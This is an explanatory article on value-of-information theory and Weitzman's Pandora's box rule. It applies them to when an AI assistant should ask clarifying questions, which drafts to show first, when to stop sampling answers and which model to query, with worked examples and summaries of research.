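# When an AI assistant should ask instead of act: optimal search theory and clarifying questions

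## When a question is worth its cost

A clarifying question is one an AI assistant asks its user before carrying out a request that could mean more than one thing. Asking takes the user's time and attention, but acting without asking risks doing the wrong thing. Economists and statisticians study the general problem as costly search, in which someone choosing among options of uncertain value can first spend resources to learn more about them. Their methods give an exact answer in the simplest case, where the assistant can ask one question and the user's reply removes all doubt.

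The user is the person whose wishes the assistant should serve. The intent is what the user wants from the request, which the assistant does not fully know. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to book a flight to London that leaves out the budget, the departure time and the user's tolerance for layovers. The assistant cannot work out these details just by being good at booking flights. The assistant's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the user's possible intents. Acting means carrying out the task on the current belief, without a further question. The cost of a question is the user's time, effort and delay, measured in the same units as the value of the task.

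Suppose a user types "Tell Sam the meeting has moved", and the address book holds two Sams, a colleague and a client. Based on past messages, the assistant estimates a probability of 0.8 that the user means the colleague and 0.2 that the user means the client. Messaging the right Sam has a value of 10. Messaging the wrong Sam has a value of −20, because it confuses him and the right Sam still turns up at the old time. Doing nothing has a value of 0. The expected value of messaging the colleague is then 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and the expected value of messaging the client is −14. If the assistant must act now, it should message the colleague.

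### The value of information

If the assistant asks "Which Sam?" and the user answers correctly, the message reaches the right person, so the expected value rises from 4 to 10. The question is therefore worth up to 6, and the assistant should ask if the user's trouble in answering is less than that.

The 6 is the value of information: the expected gain in task value from deciding after an answer instead of before it, leaving out the cost of the question. Dong and colleagues write it out for any number of intents and answers. Let b(θ) be the probability that the belief b gives to intent θ, and let U(θ, a) be the worth of action a when the intent is θ. The expected utility of an action is its worth averaged over the intents:

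EU(a | b) = Σ b(θ) U(θ, a), summed over θ

The value of acting now, V(b), is the largest of these expected utilities. A question q may bring any of several answers y, and each answer would turn the belief b into a new belief, written b_y. So the value of information is

VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b), summed over y

Subtracting the cost c gives the net value of the question. The assistant asks the question with the highest net value if that value is positive, and otherwise acts.

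An answer has value only if it might change what the assistant does. Suppose the assistant asks "Did you speak to Sam this week?" instead. A "yes" has probability 0.4 and would raise the colleague's probability to 0.95, while a "no" would lower it to 0.70. The assistant learns something either way, but it would message the colleague after either answer. The expected value is 8.5 after a "yes" and 1 after a "no", and 0.4 × 8.5 + 0.6 × 1 is 4, the same as without asking, so the question has no value. Its information gain is still positive, because information gain is the expected fall in uncertainty about intent, whether or not that fall changes what the assistant does. An assistant rewarded for information gain will therefore ask questions like this one.

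The same point can be seen in a plot of V against the probability that the user means the colleague. Each available action gives a straight line, and V follows whichever line is highest, so it makes a convex curve, one that sags between its ends. The curve is at 10 at both ends, where the assistant is certain, and drops to 0 in the middle, where doing nothing is best. An answer moves the belief outward to points whose average is the starting belief. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) defines the value of information in this way, for any decision problem with a finite value function. Spreading out the belief raises the average of V if the curve bends between the possible new beliefs, but leaves it unchanged along a straight stretch, like the one between 0.70 and 0.95.

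### Why free information cannot hurt

Convexity also means that the value of information is never negative. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies its forerunners in Leonard Savage's 1954 book, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, and a neglected 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

The proof starts with a*, the best action under the assistant's current belief b, and its expected value V(b). After any answer, a* is still available, so the best action under the new belief is at least as good as a*, judged by that belief. The new beliefs, weighted by the probability of each answer, average to the old one, so the expected value of a* still averages to V(b). An assistant that chooses again after each answer therefore does at least as well on average, and does strictly better if some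 possible answer would make another action better than a*.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the choice to setting taxes. A government that must apply one tax regime to all fifty American states cannot raise total income above what it would get by choosing the best regime for each state. Each possible answer to a question corresponds to a state, and acting without asking corresponds to applying one regime to them all.

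Ahmed and Salow attach several conditions to this guarantee. "Free" means without any cost, including time and lost opportunity. The inquiry must not affect the events on which success depends. The agent must update its probabilities correctly and then choose by expected utility. Even then, the gain holds only in expectation, since a particular answer can mislead. The guarantee still covers unreliable answers if the assistant discounts them properly, because noise lowers the value of a question but not below zero. It does not cover an assistant that treats a mistaken answer as certain.

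Ahmed and Salow also describe a case where looking first does harm. A person glances at an unmarked clock face and can tell only roughly where the hand points, so they don't know exactly what evidence the glance gave them. Ahmed and Salow show that this person can end up buying a losing bet every time. This problem is less likely with a typed reply, because the assistant can see which reply it received.

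*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers agents that hold a set of probabilities and judge each action by its worst case within that set. For such an agent, free information can have negative value (−½ in one worked example) if the agent cannot choose a plan that ignores what it learns. Good's guarantee therefore no longer holds for an assistant given a worst-case rule as a form of caution, unless the assistant can choose such a plan.

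### The rule for asking

With one question and a fully revealing answer, the formula shrinks to something a designer can work out by hand. Let p be the probability that the assistant's best guess is right, G the gain from getting it right and L the loss from getting it wrong. Acting is worth pG − (1 − p)L. Asking is worth G − c, because the task then succeeds for certain. Take one from the other, and asking wins when

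c < (1 − p)(G + L)

The right-hand side is the chance of a mistake times the difference in value between the right outcome and the wrong one. For the two Sams it is 0.2 × 30 = 6, as before. In *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026) prove the same rule for voice assistants as a confidence threshold, where an assistant should act only if p is at least 1 − c/(G + L).

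The rule applies only when acting beats doing nothing, which requires p to be above L/(G + L), or two thirds in the example. Below that point, the assistant's alternative to asking is doing nothing, which is worth 0, so "Which Sam?" is worth the full 10. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) uses this lower threshold for agents that query medical databases and may withhold an answer. If a correct answer gains 1 and a wrong one loses 1, 4 or 9, the agent should answer only when its confidence is above 0.5, 0.8 or 0.9 respectively. The result goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 rule for when a classifier should decline to classify, which Latif and colleagues adapted by replacing the refusal with a question.

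At a cost of 1, the assistant with the two Sams should act above a confidence of 0.967. If a wrong message did no harm beyond failing to reach the right person, L would be 0 and the threshold would be 0.90. Other stakes move it further:

| What a wrong message does | G + L | Act above, if a question costs 1 | Act above, if a question costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user puts it right, at an effort of 3 | 3 | 0.667 | always act |
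| It does no further harm | 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| It confuses a client (loss of 20) | 30 | 0.967 | 0.833 |
| It gives away a secret (loss of 200) | 210 | 0.995 | 0.976 |

The first row differs from the others because the user can correct a mistake with 3 units of effort. A wrong guess still ends with the right Sam informed, and the outcome is worth 7, only 3 less than if the guess had been right. At a confidence of 0.8, a question that lowers the outcome's value by 1 isn't worth asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) makes the general point that an assistant may do best to act at once when the user can easily correct it afterwards. An assistant should therefore ask fewer questions when there is an "undo send" button.

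No single confidence threshold can suit all these tasks, but many systems ask whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed number. Dong and colleagues object that designers must retune this number by hand for each task and each cost of asking. In their experiments, a correct guess in an animal-guessing game earns 1, while a correct medical diagnosis earns 10. If one question costing 0.1 could remove all doubt and a wrong guess carried no penalty, the thresholds would be 0.90 for the animal and 0.99 for the diagnosis.

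The probability p should also account for every source of error. For a voice assistant, Latif and colleagues require three things to all be true: the speaker was addressing the assistant, the speaker had the authority to make the request, and the assistant heard the words correctly. If the command was meant for someone else, p is low even when the transcript is perfect. An assistant that bases p on only one source of error will act too often.

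Even the correct p can be too coarse when mistakes differ in kind. *CATWAY* (2026) sorts commands to a robot into clear commands and three other categories, and gives each of those three its own weight. In its worked case, the robot should execute a command when the probability that it is clear exceeds the weighted sum of the other three probabilities. The weights are 5, 2 and 18, with 18 for unsafe commands. So a robot that is 90% sure a command is clear should go ahead if the remaining 10% falls in the category with weight 2, but should ask if it falls on unsafe commands.

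### From decision trees to Horvitz's thresholds

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out this method for business decisions in their 1961 book *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, decades before AI assistants. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recalled teaching it to business students as a tree with four moves: choose an experiment, see its result, choose a final act, learn the truth. The tree also describes the assistant's problem if the experiment is asking "Which Sam?" The decision-maker works backwards, first finding the best act for each possible result and then deciding whether the experiment is worth running. In his 1966 paper "Information Value Theory", Ronald Howard of Stanford argued that to measure what information is worth, one must consider the consequences as well as the probabilities.

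*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this reasoning to software that offers help unasked. Horvitz's system, LookOut, read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It used a text classifier that Horvitz initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut could then do nothing, ask whether the user wanted help, or fill in an appointment without asking.

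Horvitz gave each option two utilities, one if the user wants the service and one if the user does not, so its expected utility is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the user wants the service. Acting has the highest line when the user surely wants the service, and doing nothing has the highest when the user surely does not. Asking is seldom best at either end, but it is never very bad, and its line can be highest in the middle. The points where it then crosses the other two lines give two thresholds. The system does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

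With the Sam figures, asking is the best choice over a wide range of probabilities. If the gain is 10, the loss is 20, the cost of asking is 1 and silence is worth 0, the system should stay quiet below 0.10, ask from 0.10 to 0.95 and act above 0.95. (The upper threshold is lower than the earlier 0.967 because a "no" from this user leads to no task, whereas any answer about Sam led to a useful message.) As the cost of asking rises, the range shrinks from both ends and disappears at a cost of about 6.7.

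The thresholds also depend on circumstances. Horvitz noted that unwanted help does more harm when the user is deep in other work, so the system needs a higher probability before it acts. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the threshold is lower. In *Proactive Service Agents*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to any number of options with straight-line utilities. They warn that a fixed threshold on the probability of need is not guaranteed to be best, because two offers of help with the same probability can differ in quality and risk.

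### Setting the cost of a question

A designer can often estimate the gain and the loss, which depend on the task. The cost of a question is harder to estimate because most of it falls on the user. The first step is to express it in the task's units. If the 10 units in the Sam example stand for five minutes of the user's time, one unit is thirty seconds, and a question that takes fifteen seconds to read and answer costs half a unit, not counting the interruption.

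*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) counts three drawbacks of asking separately. The first is delay, which adds up for each period the task stays unfinished and matters more for urgent tasks. The second is notifying the person, and the third is the time they spend answering. Separating them is useful because they vary independently. A user who is watching the screen can answer "Which Sam?" almost immediately. A user on a flight needs the same few seconds to answer, but the meeting may be over by the time the reply arrives.

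The cost of interrupting someone also depends on how recently the assistant last asked a question. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a system for robots that infer a person's goal. It sets the cost high just after a question and then lowers it linearly to a minimum, which is a sensible way to stop a robot from pestering people. But the robot compares this cost with its uncertainty about the goal and ignores the consequences of a mistake. In the example of the two Sams, the uncertainty is 0.72 bits whether a wrong message costs 20 or nothing, so this comparison treats both cases the same, even though the value of the question is 6 in the first and 2 in the second.

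Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tried to measure the burden of questions more finely than by counting them. Each question adds 1 unit of burden, plus up to 1 more if it is hard to read and up to 1 more if the assistant could have found the answer elsewhere. A language model assigns the scores. Human annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions and, excluding ties, agreed with the measure about which took more effort 75% of the time. So a question's burden depends partly on its wording and on whether it was avoidable. However, the penalty for avoidable questions is better suited to grading a finished conversation than to deciding whether to ask, because an avoidable question already has little value of information, and a rule that also raised its burden would count the same fault twice.

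Someone still has to say how much task value a unit of attention is worth. LookOut let users enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Zhang and colleagues don't choose a value for attention. Instead, they report the value at which any two ways of asking do equally well. Users who value their attention more than that are better off with the assistant that asks less. *LHAW* (2026) tests a looser method, describing the user in the assistant's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 64.9% on task checkpoints when the instructions described a supervisor present in the session and waiting to answer, and 56% when they described a busy executive whom it should not disturb. Each question improved the score more with the executive (0.13%) than with the supervisor (0.09%). The model responded to the implied value of the user's attention, but the descriptions didn't give that value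 as a number, so nobody can check whether the model valued the user's attention as much as the user did.

The cost assigned to asking strongly affects when an assistant should ask. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a robot that has failed at a task and must either trust its own diagnosis or consult a person, who is right 80% of the time. At a cost of 1, the robot should ask whenever its diagnosis has less than a 0.82 chance of being right. This threshold falls to 0.59 at a cost of 3 and 0.24 at a cost of 6, and at a cost of 10 the robot should never ask.

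Underestimating the cost of a question does different damage from overestimating it. Suppose asking "Which Sam?" has a true cost of 1 and a wrong message loses 30. An assistant that treats questions as having almost no cost will ask even when it is 99% sure. Over a hundred such requests, answering costs the user 100 units and prevents, on average, one wrong message. An assistant that puts the cost at 8 will act on its guess when it is 80% sure. Over a hundred of those requests, it saves the user 100 units of answering but loses, on average, 600 in task value. A needless question never loses more than its own cost, while failing to ask can lose most of what the task was worth. That favours a low estimate of the cost where stakes are high. Where nearly all requests are clear, a low estimate causes a small loss on each one, and these losses add up.

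Zhang and colleagues tested eight language models on four kinds of customer-service work. Without a limit, the assistants asked 2.84 questions per session. Capping them at one to three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the task reward. Much of the questioning had therefore added little, as we would expect if the assistants gave too little weight to users' attention. Whether the saving makes up for the lost reward depends on how much the user values their attention.

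An assistant should not settle every question by weighing expected gains and losses. Tang and colleagues treat permission as a hard limit, so an assistant that does not know whether it may take an action outside the conversation, such as making a payment, must not take it, however large the expected gain. It may still ask for permission. In the Sam example, a high enough p justifies sending the message, but not if the user has never allowed the assistant to write to clients.

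## Choosing which option to check first: the Pandora's box rule

The formula for the value of information covers an assistant that asks one question and then acts. Often an assistant could check several things in turn, so it must also decide where to start and when to stop. Suppose it has drafted three versions of a wedding speech and can show them to the user one at a time. Reading each draft takes the user effort, and the assistant doesn't know which ones the user will like. Martin Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solves the general problem and proves that one number per option is enough to find the best plan.

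### The problem and the rule

In the Pandora's box problem, a searcher faces several closed boxes, each holding a prize of unknown value v. The searcher knows how likely each possible value is. Opening a box costs c and reveals its prize. The searcher can open the boxes in any order, stop at any time, and keep only the best prize found. The aim is to maximise the expected value of that prize minus the total cost of opening boxes. Weitzman also allowed for boxes that take time to open, with later payoffs counting for less. The rest of this section leaves out delays, as Beyhaghi and Cai (2023) do when they state the problem in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*.

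A searcher could solve the problem with Raiffa's method of working backwards through a tree. But the tree needs a branch for every set of boxes that might still be closed, combined with every prize the searcher might already hold. Ten boxes give 1,024 such sets. Weitzman replaced the tree with a reservation index s for each box, which solves

E[max(v − s, 0)] = c

The left-hand side is the expected gain from opening the box for someone who already has a sure payoff of s. If the prize is worth more than s, they gain the difference; otherwise they keep s and gain nothing. This expected gain shrinks as s grows, so only one value of s makes it equal to the cost. At that value, the searcher is indifferent between keeping s and paying to open the box. For a clarifying question, this is the payoff in hand at which the value of information equals its cost.

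Weitzman's rule has two parts:

- If you open a box, open the closed box with the highest index.
- Stop when the best prize so far exceeds the index of every closed box, and take that prize.

Each box's index depends only on that box's contents and cost, so adding a fourth draft to the three speeches would require solving only one more equation.

### Three drafts

Weitzman wrote about research projects, job offers and shop prices, but the same arithmetic applies to an assistant with drafts to show. Suppose reading each draft takes the user c = 1 unit of effort. If a draft is worth R with probability p and nothing otherwise, the equation becomes p(R − s) = c, so the index s is R − c/p.

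| Draft | Worth to the user | Average worth | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 with probability 0.5, otherwise 0 | 5 | 8 |
| B | 20 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 | 4 | 15 |
| C | 6 for certain | 6 | 5 |

The assistant should show B first, although B has the lowest average worth and will probably fail. If the user loves it, 20 exceeds both remaining indices, so the search ends with a net value of 20 − 1 = 19. Otherwise the assistant shows A. If A succeeds, 10 exceeds C's index of 5, and the search ends with 10 − 2 = 8. If A fails too, the assistant shows C and ends with 6 − 3 = 3. The expected value of the whole plan is

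0.2 × 19 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3) = 8.2

Starting with A and continuing optimally is worth 8.0, compared with 7.6 for starting with C and 7.4 for making the user read all three drafts. Like reading all three, the rule always finds the best draft, but the user reads only 2.2 drafts on average.

One-step lookahead values each check as if the assistant had to act right after it. By that measure, C has a net gain of 5, compared with 4 for A and 3 for B, so the assistant would start with C. But C will still be available if the other drafts fail, so it can wait. The reason to show a draft now is the chance that it ends the search, and a result of 20 from B would do that. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) work through a similar case in which one-step lookahead yields 11.3 and Weitzman's rule yields 11.4. They point to other cases where the difference is arbitrarily large.

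Weitzman's own example is similar. A firm is considering two technologies and will use only one. Developing alpha costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Developing omega costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. Alpha costs less, saves more on average and has the better worst case, but the firm should develop omega first. In Beyhaghi and Cai's version without delays, the indices are 70 for alpha and 140 for omega, and the average net saving is 78 if the firm starts with omega and 75 if it starts with alpha.

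The equation implies that the index doesn't depend on how bad the bad outcomes are. If a failed B were worth 7 instead of 0, B's average would rise from 4 to 9.6, but its index would still be 15. The index does depend on how good the good outcomes are, so spreading a draft's possible values further apart while keeping the average the same can raise its index but never lower it. Weitzman concluded that unlikely options with high payoffs should be prime candidates to investigate early.

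That advice depends on checks being cheap. As reading becomes more of a burden, the index of a long shot falls fastest, because the searcher expects to pay for many failures per success. The order of the three drafts ends up reversed:

| Cost of reading a draft | Index of A | Index of B | Index of C | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 15 | 5 | Show B, then A, then C, until one succeeds |
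| 3.6 | 2.8 | 2 | 2.4 | Show A, then C if A fails |
| 4.5 | 1 | −2.5 | 1.5 | Show only C |

So an assistant can reasonably show the bold draft first to a user with a free afternoon and the safe one first to a user boarding a plane.

### Why the rule is optimal

Weitzman proved the rule by induction on the number of closed boxes, showing that any plan that opens a lower-index box first does worse than one that opens the highest-index box first. The proof takes several pages of algebra. *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search* (Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl, 2016) gives a much shorter argument, borrowed from the pricing of financial options. The paper studies auctions in which bidders must pay to learn what an item is worth to them.

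Suppose an investor offers to pay the cost of showing draft B in exchange for any value above its index of 15 if the user takes it. The investor pays 1 and receives 5 with probability 0.2, so breaks even on average. The user now sees B for free but can get at most 15 from it. An investor would break even on any box under the same deal, because the index s is defined so that the expected excess of the value v over s equals the inspection cost c. With such an investor for every box, the searcher pays nothing and receives min(v, s), the smaller of v and s, from the box it takes.

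The investors cannot profit on average, whatever the searcher does. They break even only if the searcher always takes a prize that turns out to be worth more than its index. If the searcher finds such a prize and takes a different one, the investor has paid for the inspection and gets nothing back. The searcher and the investors together receive the prize minus the costs, just as a searcher without investors would. So no plan can be worth more than the average of min(v, s) for the box it takes, and this cannot be more than the average of the highest min(v, s) among all the boxes.

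Weitzman's rule reaches this ceiling because it meets two conditions. First, the investors break even, which requires the searcher to take any prize above its box's index. When the searcher finds such a prize, every closed box has an index below it, so the searcher stops. Any earlier prize was below this box's index, or the searcher would have stopped sooner, so the new prize is the best and the searcher takes it. Second, the searcher ends up with the box that has the highest min(v, s). Any box still closed at the end has an index below the prize taken and no higher than the chosen box's index, so its min(v, s) cannot be larger. Among the opened boxes, the one with the best prize also has the highest min(v, s), because otherwise the searcher would have stopped earlier.

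This gives a second way to value the plan for the three drafts. Replacing each value by min(v, s) makes B worth 15 with probability 0.2, A worth 8 with probability 0.5 and C worth 5 for certain, all free to inspect. The average of the best one is

0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5) = 8.2

This matches the value from the tree. The argument also accounts for the losses from a bad order. If the assistant starts with A and the user values it at 10, it should still show B, whose index is 15. One time in ten, both succeed and the user takes B, so A's investor misses out on 2. This lowers the average value by 0.2, which is the whole difference between 8.2 and 8.0. Starting with C leaves C's investor short by 1 whenever the user ends up with A or B. This happens 60% of the time, so the average value falls by 0.6, from 8.2 to 7.6.

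### What the rule assumes

The proof assumes that the options are independent, so opening one box reveals nothing about the prize in another. Drafts for the same user may well break this assumption, since someone who dislikes the jokes in B may also dislike the ones in A. The proof also assumes that the searcher must inspect a box before taking it, but an assistant could send a draft that the user has never read. If the searcher could take closed boxes, it could collect prizes without the investors' help, and the ceiling would no longer hold.

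The searcher has to know the probabilities in advance. For the drafts, the assistant would have to know that this user has a 20% chance of loving B, which is hard to know about a new user.

The rule assumes that the searcher keeps exactly one prize and can return to any opened box. Both conditions suit the speech, because the user will give only one speech and can return to an earlier draft. They suit a restaurant search less well if tables fill up while the user thinks. Merging the best parts of two drafts would also break the first condition. *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) examines which other objectives leave a rule of this kind optimal, and notes that Weitzman did not expect the rule to generalise to them.

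The rule also requires that there be no limit on how many boxes can be opened. If the user will read only one draft, the assistant should show C, which is worth 5 after subtracting the effort of reading it. If the user will read two, showing B and then A, the order given by the indices, is worth 6.2, while showing B and then C is worth 7. A cap on questions, like the one Zhang and colleagues tested, therefore changes which questions the assistant should ask, as well as how many.

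Weitzman listed further departures from the model, including risk aversion, deadlines and searching several boxes at once, as an assistant does when it shows two drafts side by side. He admitted the simple rule depends on the model's assumptions more than one might suppose. He still thought any good search plan should include something like it, though he allowed that this might be wishful thinking.

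### The link to the Gittins index

The reservation index is a special case of the Gittins index, which John Gittins developed for the multi-armed bandit problem. In that problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown odds, and each play yields both a payout and information about that machine. Scully and Terenin retell an anecdote in which a mathematician, told that the problem had been solved, replied that it was not the sort of problem that can be solved.

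Gittins's solution treats each option as a process that advances one step whenever the searcher works on it and otherwise stays the same. An option's index comes from comparing the option in its current state with only one alternative, a sure payoff that the searcher can take at any time. The index is the payoff at which the searcher is indifferent between taking it now and working on the option for at least one more step. Gittins proved that always working on the option with the highest index is optimal if the options are independent.

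A box in Weitzman's problem is about the simplest such process. It starts closed, then becomes open with a known prize, and ends when the searcher takes the prize. The index of a closed box is s, and the index of an open box is the prize inside. Weitzman's two instructions then combine into a single rule that the searcher always acts on the box with the highest index. The searcher opens that box if it is closed, or takes the prize and stops if it is open.

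The general version also covers checks that come in stages. Beyhaghi and Cai describe a result by Kleinberg and colleagues for boxes that have a cost at each stage of inspection and that the searcher can give up on partway. Suppose the assistant can show an outline of draft B for 0.25 before showing the full text, instead of showing the whole draft at once for 1. There is a 60% chance that the user rejects the draft after seeing the outline. Otherwise, the full text costs another 0.75 and has an even chance of being worth 20. The chance of success is still 0.2, but the expected cost falls from 1 to 0.55, so B's index rises from 15 to 17.25. If the user likes the outline, the index rises again to 18.5 and the assistant should show the full draft. If not, the assistant moves on to A.

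### When to stop generating answers

Researchers have applied Weitzman's rule in language-model systems to decide how many answers to generate and which model to use. Each box in these systems holds a model's output or an estimate of how good that output will be, and a scoring model or an answer key determines the value of the prize. Opening a box reveals nothing new about what the user wants, so a user who asked for the wrong thing would get a very good answer to the wrong request.

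Best-of-N sampling is a common way to improve a language model's answers. The system generates N responses, scores them with a reward model trained to predict which responses people prefer, and keeps the best. N is usually fixed, so the system keeps generating even after finding an excellent response. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats each response as a box. All the boxes come from the same model and prompt, so they share one index, and the order doesn't matter. The system should generate until a response scores above the index.

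If scores followed an exponential distribution with mean m, and each response cost c to sample, the index would be m × ln(m/c). With a mean of 10 and a cost of 1, the system should keep sampling until a response scores at least about 23, which takes ten responses on average. The index falls as the sampling cost increases and rises when very high scores are more likely. *BEACON* (2025), another method for deciding when to stop sampling, starts from the same threshold.

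In practice, nobody knows the distribution of scores for a new prompt. Kalayci and colleagues estimate it as responses come in by fitting a curve to the scores above the median. They use this estimate to calculate an upper bound on the index, and the system stops when its best response scores higher than this bound. The bound is high when the system has seen few responses, which helps keep it from stopping too soon. Because the same score can mean different things on different prompts, the method converts each score into an estimated chance that a user would accept the response. The benchmark is a response in the top 1% of what the model could produce for that prompt.

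The experiment covered 200 prompts, four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models, which makes 1,600 combinations. Each combination had 960 generated responses, replayed in 100 random orders. The adaptive method needed 15–35% fewer responses than best-of-N to reach the same quality, with the largest savings at the strictest quality targets. When both methods generated the same number of responses on average, the adaptive one found the better response a little over 54% of the time at most cost levels. Adaptive stopping therefore saves a useful amount of computation but improves the answers only slightly. The reward models supplied both the stopping signal and the final grade, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have liked the responses equally well.

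### Which model to query

When a system can call several models, the boxes differ, so the order matters again. *Online Pandora's Box for Contextual LLM Cascading* (Belloni, Chen and Wei, 2026) studies a firm that sends each request to one model, looks at the output, and then either uses it or tries another model. In the paper's example, an expensive model costs 0.5 and always produces an output worth 1, while a cheap model costs 0.01 and succeeds a tenth of the time. A firm that can use only one model should choose the expensive one and earn 0.5. But the cheap model has an index of 0.9 and the expensive one 0.5, so under Weitzman's rule the firm tries the cheap model first and uses the expensive one if it fails. This raises the expected value to 0.54.

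The firm has to learn the indices as requests arrive, and the indices may depend on the type of request. Belloni and colleagues estimate each index directly from the features of the request, without first estimating the whole distribution of outputs. They add a margin for uncertainty so that the system keeps trying models it has little data on. They prove that, under their assumptions, the total loss compared with a fully informed searcher grows roughly with the square root of the number of requests, so the average loss per request shrinks towards zero.

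Belloni and colleagues ran their experiments on 30,000 requests with three simulated language models. When the best order was the same for every request, a fully informed searcher earned 0.523 per request. The new method fell short of that by 0.008 even when it started without any data, while a method that could query only one model per request fell short by 0.109. After 1,000 practice requests, FrugalGPT, an earlier system that tries models in a fixed order, did as well as the new method. When the best order varied between requests, FrugalGPT fell short by 0.017 and the new method by 0.005. Belloni and colleagues had set the costs so that a fully informed searcher would query about one and a half models per request, which put any method limited to one query at a disadvantage.

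*Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule earlier, before any model has produced a full answer. The system always has a forecast of how well each model will do, which takes little compute and is based on similar past prompts. Opening a box means spending more compute on a better forecast. For mathematics problems, a second model reads the first 20 tokens of a candidate model's reasoning and predicts whether the answer will be right. The system may also choose a model without opening its box, so the paper uses an approximate version of the rule that allows for this.

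They compared it with simpler policies on three tasks: choosing between two models for mathematics, among three for factual questions (two of which could search a document collection), and among more than 100 on a standard benchmark. Each figure below is the cost of the forecasts plus the loss from not choosing the best model, averaged over a range of forecast prices, so lower is better.

| Policy | Mathematics | Factual questions | Over 100 models |
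|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay for a better forecast | 0.117 | 0.150 | 0.393 |
| Always pay, for every model | 0.128 | 0.141 | 2.356 |
| Pay for randomly chosen models | 0.175 | 0.162 | 0.438 |
| Pay for the closest contenders | 0.105 | 0.128 | 0.389 |
| Pandora's box rule | 0.105 | 0.118 | 0.386 |

The random policy requested as many additional forecasts as the Pandora's box rule and did worse than requesting none, so a system gains from inspection only if it inspects the right options. Checking the models whose initial forecasts were closest to the best one worked nearly as well as using the indices. However, Fisch and colleagues used the Pandora's box rule to set the number of additional forecasts for that policy. A designer using the simpler policy alone would still have to work out how many inspections are worthwhile.

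## Where the Pandora's box rule fails for clarifying questions

A conversation can break several assumptions behind Weitzman's rule. An assistant can act without asking, the possible meanings of a request exclude one another, and one answer can change the value of many actions. Some of these differences barely worsen the assistant's decisions, but others would lead an assistant following the rule to greatly underestimate the value of a question.

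### Acting without a check

Optional inspection is the variant of the Pandora's box problem in which the searcher may take an option without inspecting it. Of the three speech drafts, C is certain to be worth 6, so the user learns nothing by reading it. The assistant should still show B and then A, and hand over C unread if both fail. This saves the user 1 unit of effort in the 40% of cases where both fail, which raises the plan's value from 8.2 to 8.6.

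Doval (2018), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, analysed this variant by giving each box a second number beside its reservation index. The backup value x solves

E[max(x − v, 0)] = c

The left-hand side is the expected loss that an inspection prevents for someone who would otherwise take the box unseen and has a sure payoff of x to fall back on. With one box and one sure alternative, the backup value and the index determine the best choice. Draft A has a backup value of 2 and an index of 8. If the user already has an old speech worth less than 2, the assistant should hand over A unread, because the old speech is too poor a fallback to justify reading A first. If the old speech is worth more than 8, the user should keep it and ignore A. Reading A is worthwhile only if the old speech is worth between 2 and 8.

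Being able to choose an alternative without inspecting it changes when a search should continue. *Pricing Information in Search with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Zhang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a buyer, or the buyer's AI agent, compares two alternatives. Each is equally likely to be worth 0, 5 or 10, and the buyer can pay 1 for a report on either. If the first report shows 10, the buyer keeps that alternative. If it shows 0, the buyer takes the other one without a report. The second report is worth buying only if the first shows 5, because it then raises the expected value of the choice from 5 to 6.67. Under Weitzman's rule, both alternatives have an index of 7, so the buyer would also pay for the second report after a 0.

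With several boxes, the option of taking one unseen can also change the best order of inspection. In Doval's example, a student has offers from several schools and can visit each before choosing, but each visit reduces the student's payoff by 0.25. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. School B is worth 0 or 3 with equal probability. A's index is 4 and B's is 2.5, so under Weitzman's rule the student visits A first. But if the student visits B first and finds it worthless, they can accept A without a visit. The expected payoff works out to 2.625 when starting with B and 2.5625 when starting with A.

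Doval then adds school C, which is worth 10 with probability 0.05, 1.5 with probability 17/60, and otherwise nothing. Its index is 5, and the student should visit it first. If C is worthless, the student should visit B next, as before. If C is worth 1.5, Doval has the student return to Weitzman's order and visit A next. With these figures, visiting A or B next is worth the same, 2.625, but if C's middle value were 1.8, visiting A next would be strictly better. So the best order for A and B can depend on what the student found at C, and no fixed ranking of the schools gives the best order in every case. Scully and Terenin attribute the difficulty to the option of taking a closed box unseen. Whether to open a box or take it unseen depends on the contents of the boxes already opened, so a number calculated from that box alone can't determine the choice.

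The optimal policy is still simple in some cases. Doval proves that once the best prize so far exceeds the backup value of every closed box, the option of taking a box unseen is worthless and Weitzman's rule is optimal from then on. If all the boxes cost the same to inspect and differ only in how widely their values spread around a common average, the searcher should follow Weitzman's order throughout and consider taking a box unseen only when it is the last one left. That order starts with the most widely spread boxes, which are the most worth inspecting, and leaves the least spread box, which is the best one to take unseen, for last.

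### How hard the exact answer is to find

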